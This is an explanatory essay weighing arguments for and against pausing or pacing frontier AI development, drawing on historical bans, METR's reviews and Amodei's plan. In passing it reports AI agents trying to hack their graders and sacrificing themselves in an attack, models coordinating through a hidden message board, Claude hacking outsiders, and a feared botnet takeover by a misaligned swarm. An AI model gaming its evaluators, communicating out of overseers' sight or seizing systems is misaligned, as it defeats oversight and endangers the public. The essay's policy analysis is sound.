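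His chart exaggerates this trend because he left out every ban that was still in force. A ban that began 20 years before he made the chart could appear on it only if it had lasted less than 20 years, while one from 1600 could appear even if it had lasted for centuries. Recent bans would therefore look shorter even if the typical length of a ban had not changed. Kelly's conclusion is also a weaker objection to a pause than to a permanent ban, since a pause is meant to postpone development.

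### How does AI compare?

Like nuclear weapons, frontier AI depends on equipment that few suppliers can make, although checking how people use AI chips is harder than finding a uranium plant. Heninger argues that concentration makes restriction easier, because most innovation in an industry happens in a few cities, and when regulation crushes one of these clusters, the work usually doesn't move abroad. He concludes that preventing a new technology is easier than stopping others from copying it. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that, for weapons, stopping others is easier, because major powers would rather keep a technology from others than give it up themselves. Their view seems to fit AI better, since China already has its own cluster just months behind the American one.

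Public opposition has helped to restrain several technologies, and Maas thought in 2022 that AI faced less of it. By autumn 2026, most Americans told pollsters that AI was developing too fast. Accidents can strengthen such opposition for years, as Fukushima did for nuclear power, and the attack on Hugging Face might do the same for AI. Korzekwa adds that regulators have a reason to be cautious too, because people blame them for approving something that goes wrong but rarely for delaying something good. However, the public doesn't always draw the conclusion experts want from an accident. Korzekwa thinks the Chernobyl disaster was a reason to design reactors responsibly, but many people took it as a reason to abolish them.

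AI also has features that have made other technologies hard to stop. Maas thinks restraint is easier when a project takes many years and earns nothing along the way. But AI companies can sell each new model, and the rewards are far larger than those from ozone-destroying chemicals. AI also has obvious military uses.

Whether AI has a substitute depends partly on what governments fund. Drago points out that wind and solar power were once too expensive to replace fossil fuels, and that subsidies helped make them competitive. He wants similar support for AI that helps people work instead of replacing them. Specialised systems could also provide many of AI's medical and commercial benefits, but military leaders who expect a rival to build superintelligence probably won't accept them as a substitute.

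Countries may also find it harder to decide that they have enough AI than that they have enough nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union could agree to cut their nuclear arsenals because each could already survive an attack and strike back, so another warhead added little. Emery-Xu and colleagues say nobody knows whether the incentive to take risks with AI will fade in the same way. If each improvement keeps bringing a large advantage, countries will still be tempted to break a limit.

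Ending an AI pause could also be difficult. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) reviews treaties on weapons, the climate and the ozone layer, and finds that none sets out conditions for ending the whole agreement. Most of them cover only how a dissatisfied country can leave. Biologists set a better precedent for a temporary halt in 1974, when they declared one on some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They met at Asilomar, California, the next year, agreed on safety rules and resumed their work. But the halt covered a small field with little money or military power at stake, and the scientists were the most determined to end it. A later conference on AI at Asilomar produced principles but no concrete measures to contain the risk.

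The most important difference between AI and earlier technologies may be how much failure the world can tolerate. Korzekwa notes that two nuclear power plants are roughly twice as risky as one, whereas a single powerful AI system might threaten everyone. Nuclear non-proliferation counts as a success even though nine countries have the bomb, but a restriction on AI would have failed completely if nine countries had a misaligned superintelligence. Barnett thinks that if someone built a catastrophically dangerous model despite a limit on training, governments would have to monitor even small clusters of chips that could run it.

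## Why do some safety researchers argue for a pause that may never come?

Many people who call for a pause don't expect to get one soon. MIRI admits that governments lack the political will to adopt its proposed treaty, and both Trump and Chinese state media dismissed even Amodei's milder plan. After those reactions, Alberto guessed in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the slowdown wasn't happening, but he examined the plan anyway. People who keep asking for a pause think the request can do some good even if governments refuse it, or that they should make it regardless.

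### What would a year or two buy?

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. That year's models couldn't act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. He compares safety research on them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

Two developments in 2026 changed Amodei's mind. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Then, in the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei worries that in 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

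He now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI development goes right and wrong. If slowing down gained a year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, and companies spent the time on alignment, he thinks they could greatly reduce the risk. They would take longer to align and safeguard each model, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so. The public would also get more time to decide how society should use AI. His plan has three steps, which needn't happen in order:

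1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company admits outside evaluators, as Anthropic has promised to do, and lets them check training processes as well as finished models.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

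For the second step, Amodei asked for waivers from antitrust law. Altman replied the next day that companies could start building confidence without waiting for an exemption or new legislation, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*.

The evaluation group METR has given the best reason to think that time matters. In October, its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would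 detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but made no redactions. The company had already raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

If limited capability keeps the risk low, the risk will rise as models improve, and they are improving faster. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because AI was doing some of the research. The true figure could be from about 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. If dangerous capabilities were two years away at the old pace, they would be one year away at twice that pace, and a company that halved its speed would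 only regain the lost year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Amodei's interest, and the people who want more

Amodei has a large financial interest in a plan that slows the industry without stopping it. Anthropic was among the leaders when he published the essay and, as Karpf points out, was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Amodei himself says one advantage of coordinated pacing is that developers wouldn't have to give up their commercial position.

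Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, has listed ways Anthropic's conduct doesn't fit its warnings. For example, the company spends heavily on using AI to speed up its own research, and it revised its safety policy to drop a promise to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reprints a reply in which Amodei defends the new policy as more flexible and lists decisions that cost the company money. Anthropic had its powerful Mythos models in February 2026, for instance, but didn't make them generally available until June, when its safeguards against cyberattacks were stronger. He thinks the company gave up a good part of a several-month lead by waiting.

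Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* contrasts the faster pace that METR found with Amodei's appeal, but most of the year that METR measured came before the appeal. The finding is therefore less damaging to Amodei than it looks, though it does show how much Anthropic would have to change to keep its word.

David Krueger, who wants an indefinite worldwide moratorium, treated the letter that AI company employees signed in July as a wake-up call, though others in the field thought it was too soft, according to The AI Daily Brief. Alex Amadori, of ControlAI, had already objected to an essay that Amodei published in June. Amadori argued that humanity can survive superintelligence only if governments restrict the development of powerful AI worldwide, not just its release. MIRI's researchers think it could take decades to make superintelligence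 safe, so by their estimate a year or two of slower progress would do little to solve the problem.

These researchers disagree with Amodei mainly about how hard alignment is. If a couple of years of concentrated work would solve most of the problem, pacing would bring most of the benefits of a moratorium with far fewer downsides. If the work takes decades, pacing would postpone a disaster by a year or two. That has some value, since eight billion people would live a little longer, but it isn't what Amodei is promising. No one knows which is true. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) warns that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that training may just teach models to do well on alignment tests.

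### Would a pause make AI more dangerous?

Nora Belrose, then a researcher at the nonprofit EleutherAI, argued in 2023 that a pause would backfire. Her first reason, which resembles Amodei's view that year, is that researchers learn to make AI safe by working with capable models. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, they had nothing like a general AI system to study, so they wrote theory, argued on internet forums and ran toy experiments. Belrose regards those years as an accidental pause and thinks they produced very little. MIRI, which led the field at the time, has since said that its efforts failed.

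This objection was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Researchers now have models that cheat, hack and try to fool their graders, and they could keep studying those models if larger training runs stopped. But the objection could become stronger again, because by 2028 the models of 2026 may look like bacteria too, and lessons from them may not apply to a superintelligence. Belrose also argued that alignment research and capabilities research are almost inseparable. For instance, training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it both better behaved and more useful. This overlap is a serious problem for a treaty that restricts research, as MIRI's would, but a much smaller one for Amodei's plan, under which companies keep training.

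Her second reason is that progress could jump when a pause ends. During the pause, chipmakers would keep producing chips and researchers would keep having ideas, so developers would build up a stock of unused computing power and methods, known as an overhang. If the compute a developer can afford triples every year, its first training run after a two-year pause could be nine times as large as its last one before the pause. Society would then face all at once a change that would otherwise have come in several steps.

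Pacing has the same problem in a milder form. If a rule let training runs grow by half each year, they would be 2.25 times as large after two years. A developer could then make a fourfold jump on the day the rule ended. Governments could prevent this by raising the limit in stages and testing models at each stage, but they would have to insist on this just when developers were most impatient to resume faster growth. The jump might also be less than fourfold, because companies would buy fewer chips if they couldn't train with them.

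Belrose also expected a pause to push research towards countries with less oversight. Supporters of a worldwide moratorium reply that this assumes countries can't control AI together, which is the point in dispute. Their reply works for a global agreement but not for a national pause. A Chinese developer is only about three months behind the American leaders, so a year-long American pause could well give the lead to a company that American evaluators have no power over.

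### When is a small chance worth pursuing?

An unlikely pause may still be worth working for if it would reduce the risk enough. Suppose a campaign has a 5 per cent chance of bringing about a pause that cuts the risk of catastrophe by 4 percentage points. Its expected benefit is:

0.05 × 4 = 0.2 percentage points.

If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, reducing its probability by 0.2 percentage points would save 16 million lives on average. So even if critics are right that the campaign for a pause will probably fail, that may not be a reason to abandon it.

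But suppose there is also a 10 per cent chance that the campaign backfires and raises the risk by 2 points. The expected harm is:

0.10 × 2 = 0.2 percentage points,

which cancels the benefit exactly. The dispute therefore turns on how likely a backfire is and how much damage it would do. The table shows how likely a backfire would have to be to cancel the same 0.2-point benefit.

| How much a backfire would raise the risk | Chance of backfire that cancels the benefit |
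|---|---|
| 1 point | 20% |
| 2 points | 10% |
| 4 points | 5% |
| 8 points | 2.5% |

All these numbers are made up, and nobody can measure the real ones. Polls and experiments give little sign that extinction warnings repel the public, so that kind of backfire looks fairly unlikely. The founding of OpenAI is more troubling, because fear of AI helped to create a company that then sped up the race. A campaigner's estimate is incomplete if it leaves out the chance that warnings will speed up AI development.

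The calculation also covers a whole campaign, while a donor or volunteer needs to know how much a little more effort would add. If one group's work raised the chance of a pause from 5 to 5.1 per cent, the benefit would be 0.004 points. The group might achieve more by spending the same money on alignment research or defences against cyberattacks.

A successful pause would also delay the benefits of AI. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a third of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to 20 million deaths, as many as a 0.25% risk of everyone dying would cause on average. A pause that cut the risk by 4 percentage points would save 320 million lives on average, so it would be worthwhile unless it lasted more than 16 years. For someone who thinks it would cut the risk by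 only 0.1 points, five months would be too long. This calculation leaves out future generations, who would never be born if humanity went extinct, and the suffering of people who are ill but don't die.

Temporary halts can outlast their original purpose. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium affecting its older nuclear plants. It then decided to give up nuclear power altogether, and the last reactors closed in 2023. One remedy is to let AI training resume once developers can show that their systems are safe, rather than on a fixed date. But this runs into Cotra's point about measurement. Without agreed methods for testing safety, a government could extend the pause indefinitely or end it because of a worthless test.

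### Can plans made now be useful after a crisis?

The employees' letter in July asked for the means to slow AI development, not for an immediate slowdown. *Pacing the Frontier*, a summary of the signers' comments, includes one signer who thought that pacing might never be needed but "cannot be safely invented in the middle of a crisis". Another, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thought the world might urgently want an international slowdown or even an indefinite ban, and that nobody could build the trust and infrastructure for either at short notice. Amodei described an earlier version of this strategy in June, writing that safety advocates had concentrated on measures such as transparency laws and chip controls partly to "tee up a fast reaction in the future".

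The events of 2026 support this reason for the mildest kind of limit, outside evaluation. METR had spent years evaluating models for AI companies before the Hugging Face attack. According to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, METR began studying how fast the company was progressing well before Amodei promised to admit outside evaluators. So an experienced group already existed when AI companies wanted independent evaluators in September, though nothing comparable was ready for a verified halt to training.

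Even someone who thinks a moratorium is a fantasy has good reason to want better monitoring, because it could help companies notice problems sooner. For months, OpenAI trained models that had access to what amounted to a shared message board. According to Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the company detected this only after the attack.

Preparing policies for a crisis also carries a risk, because frightened legislators may adopt whatever is ready. The United States passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and it included surveillance powers that officials had wanted for years. A plan for monitoring chips and researchers could pass just as quickly, with as little scrutiny.

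The Internet Governance Project (2026), a policy group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, opposes a pause. It doubts that anyone could enforce one on a powerful country, and argues that an effective one would require worldwide surveillance and control of computing. Belrose similarly feared that enforcing a pause would make the future more totalitarian.

Supporters reply that governments already control nuclear material and chemical weapons without a global police state, and that large data centres are no harder to control. This is a fair answer for a rule covering a few hundred enormous data centres, but it is much less reassuring about MIRI's draft, which covers far smaller collections of chips and also restricts research. People who draw up plans now can at least argue in public about limits on enforcement powers, which they probably couldn't do in the weeks after a disaster.

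### Does calling AI unstoppable help to make it so?

If everyone believes that nobody can slow AI development, nobody will try, and the belief will appear to be correct. Karpf distrusts Amodei's plan but agrees with its supporters on this point, and writes that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable.

Developers in a stag hunt hold back only if they trust each other to do the same. Talk of an unstoppable race lowers that trust, and public commitments can raise it. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that he expected and hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until companies share safety standards. A rival that believes him has less reason to race. The July letter may have had a similar effect inside the companies, because it let employees see how many colleagues shared their worries. One signer, an OpenAI employee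 who writes as roon, said that if a magic button could cause a global slowdown, he would press it that day.

Amodei's change of position suggests that ideas about what is possible can shift quickly. He used to say that AI couldn't be stopped, because rival countries would carry on and investors with trillions of dollars at stake opposed even slight limits. In June 2026 he wrote that safety advocates had asked for modest measures because these "felt like all that was possible". The same month he called for governments to have the power to block the release of a model, an idea he remembers as being at or beyond the edge of acceptable opinion. By September, senators were considering a bill that would let courts block releases.

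However, the Hugging Face attack happened in between, and it may have changed more minds than any argument about inevitability. Trump heard the companies' appeals and still refused. Some obstacles also don't depend on what people believe. A model that thousands of people have downloaded will remain available even if they become optimistic about regulation, and a small cluster is hard to find even if people think the search can succeed. The argument about self-fulfilling belief applies to what companies, voters and governments choose to do, so it is a good reply to the objection that they will never agree, but not to the objection that inspectors could never check.

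### Do radical demands help moderate ones?

A call for a total ban might make a slower pace look reasonable by comparison. Researchers who study social movements call this a radical flank effect. The effect is positive when an extreme group wins support for moderate groups, and negative when it discredits everyone who shares its cause.

Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested the idea in 2022 in two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group and a second group that was either moderate or radical. The description of the first group stayed the same, but people supported it more when the second group was radical. The first group seemed less radical by contrast, so people identified with it more.

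In the experiments, the effect came from radical tactics, such as destroying property, and not from radical aims. Krueger and MIRI have radical aims but use ordinary tactics such as books, interviews and draft treaties, so the experiments give little reason to expect their demands to make Amodei's proposal more acceptable.

Later evidence is mixed. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports two experiments. In one, with 485 people, on protests at a British university over sustainable catering, a radical group increased support for the moderates. In the other, with 455 people, on opposition to fracking in the United States, support for the radicals fell instead, and participants who sympathised with the cause reacted more strongly to the choice of tactics.

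A study of real protests points towards a positive effect. Researchers surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil blocked London's M25 motorway for a week in November 2022. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also came to identify more with, and give more support to, Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group.

Willer and Feinberg also produced some of the best evidence that radical action does harm. With Chloe Kovacheff, they ran six experiments on movements including animal rights and opposition to Donald Trump. People identified less with a cause after reading about protests that were highly disruptive or harmful to others, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. The two sets of results are compatible because a radical group can lose support for itself and still make a separate moderate group look better, as long as the public can tell them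 apart.

That condition may not hold for AI. Industry super PACs call both people who want a ban and legislators who want safety tests "doomers", and an attack like the one on Altman's home makes it easier to discredit them all. Moderates can also use radical proposals to make their own look more reasonable. In 2023, some supporters of a halt complained that Amodei had used Anthropic's voluntary safety policy to make a moratorium look like the most extreme version of an extreme position. If so, the contrast helped the moderate proposal at the expense of the radical one, which is a bad outcome for anyone who thinks only a halt would work.

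### Should people say what they believe, whatever the effect?

Some researchers would keep warning about AI even if they concluded that doing so was bad strategy. If they think AI may kill everyone, they believe they owe it to other people to say so, much as a doctor owes a patient an honest diagnosis. In their view, people who might die because of a technology have a right to know how dangerous its developers think it is, and anyone who keeps quiet for tactical reasons is making the decision for them.

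In 2023, supporters of a halt accused many of their colleagues in AI safety of praising the companies' voluntary policies in public while privately believing that progress towards AGI should stop. A movement that hides its aims also takes a practical risk, because opponents who discover them will have a fair reason to distrust everything else it says.

AI companies can also lose trust by playing down danger. According to Calvin's list, Anthropic told Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later retreated from that statement, and Amodei has accepted that the company could have handled it better.

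But a duty to be honest leaves campaigners free to choose what to emphasise. A campaigner who worries most about extinction can talk to parents about chatbots and children, provided they believe what they say and don't conceal the larger aim when asked. The duty does forbid exaggeration. Plenty of safety researchers think the risk of an AI takeover is serious but well below 50 per cent, and prefer many partial measures to a single demand for a halt. If they tried to win a pause by telling the public that extinction was certain, they would breach the duty that is supposed to justify their speaking out.
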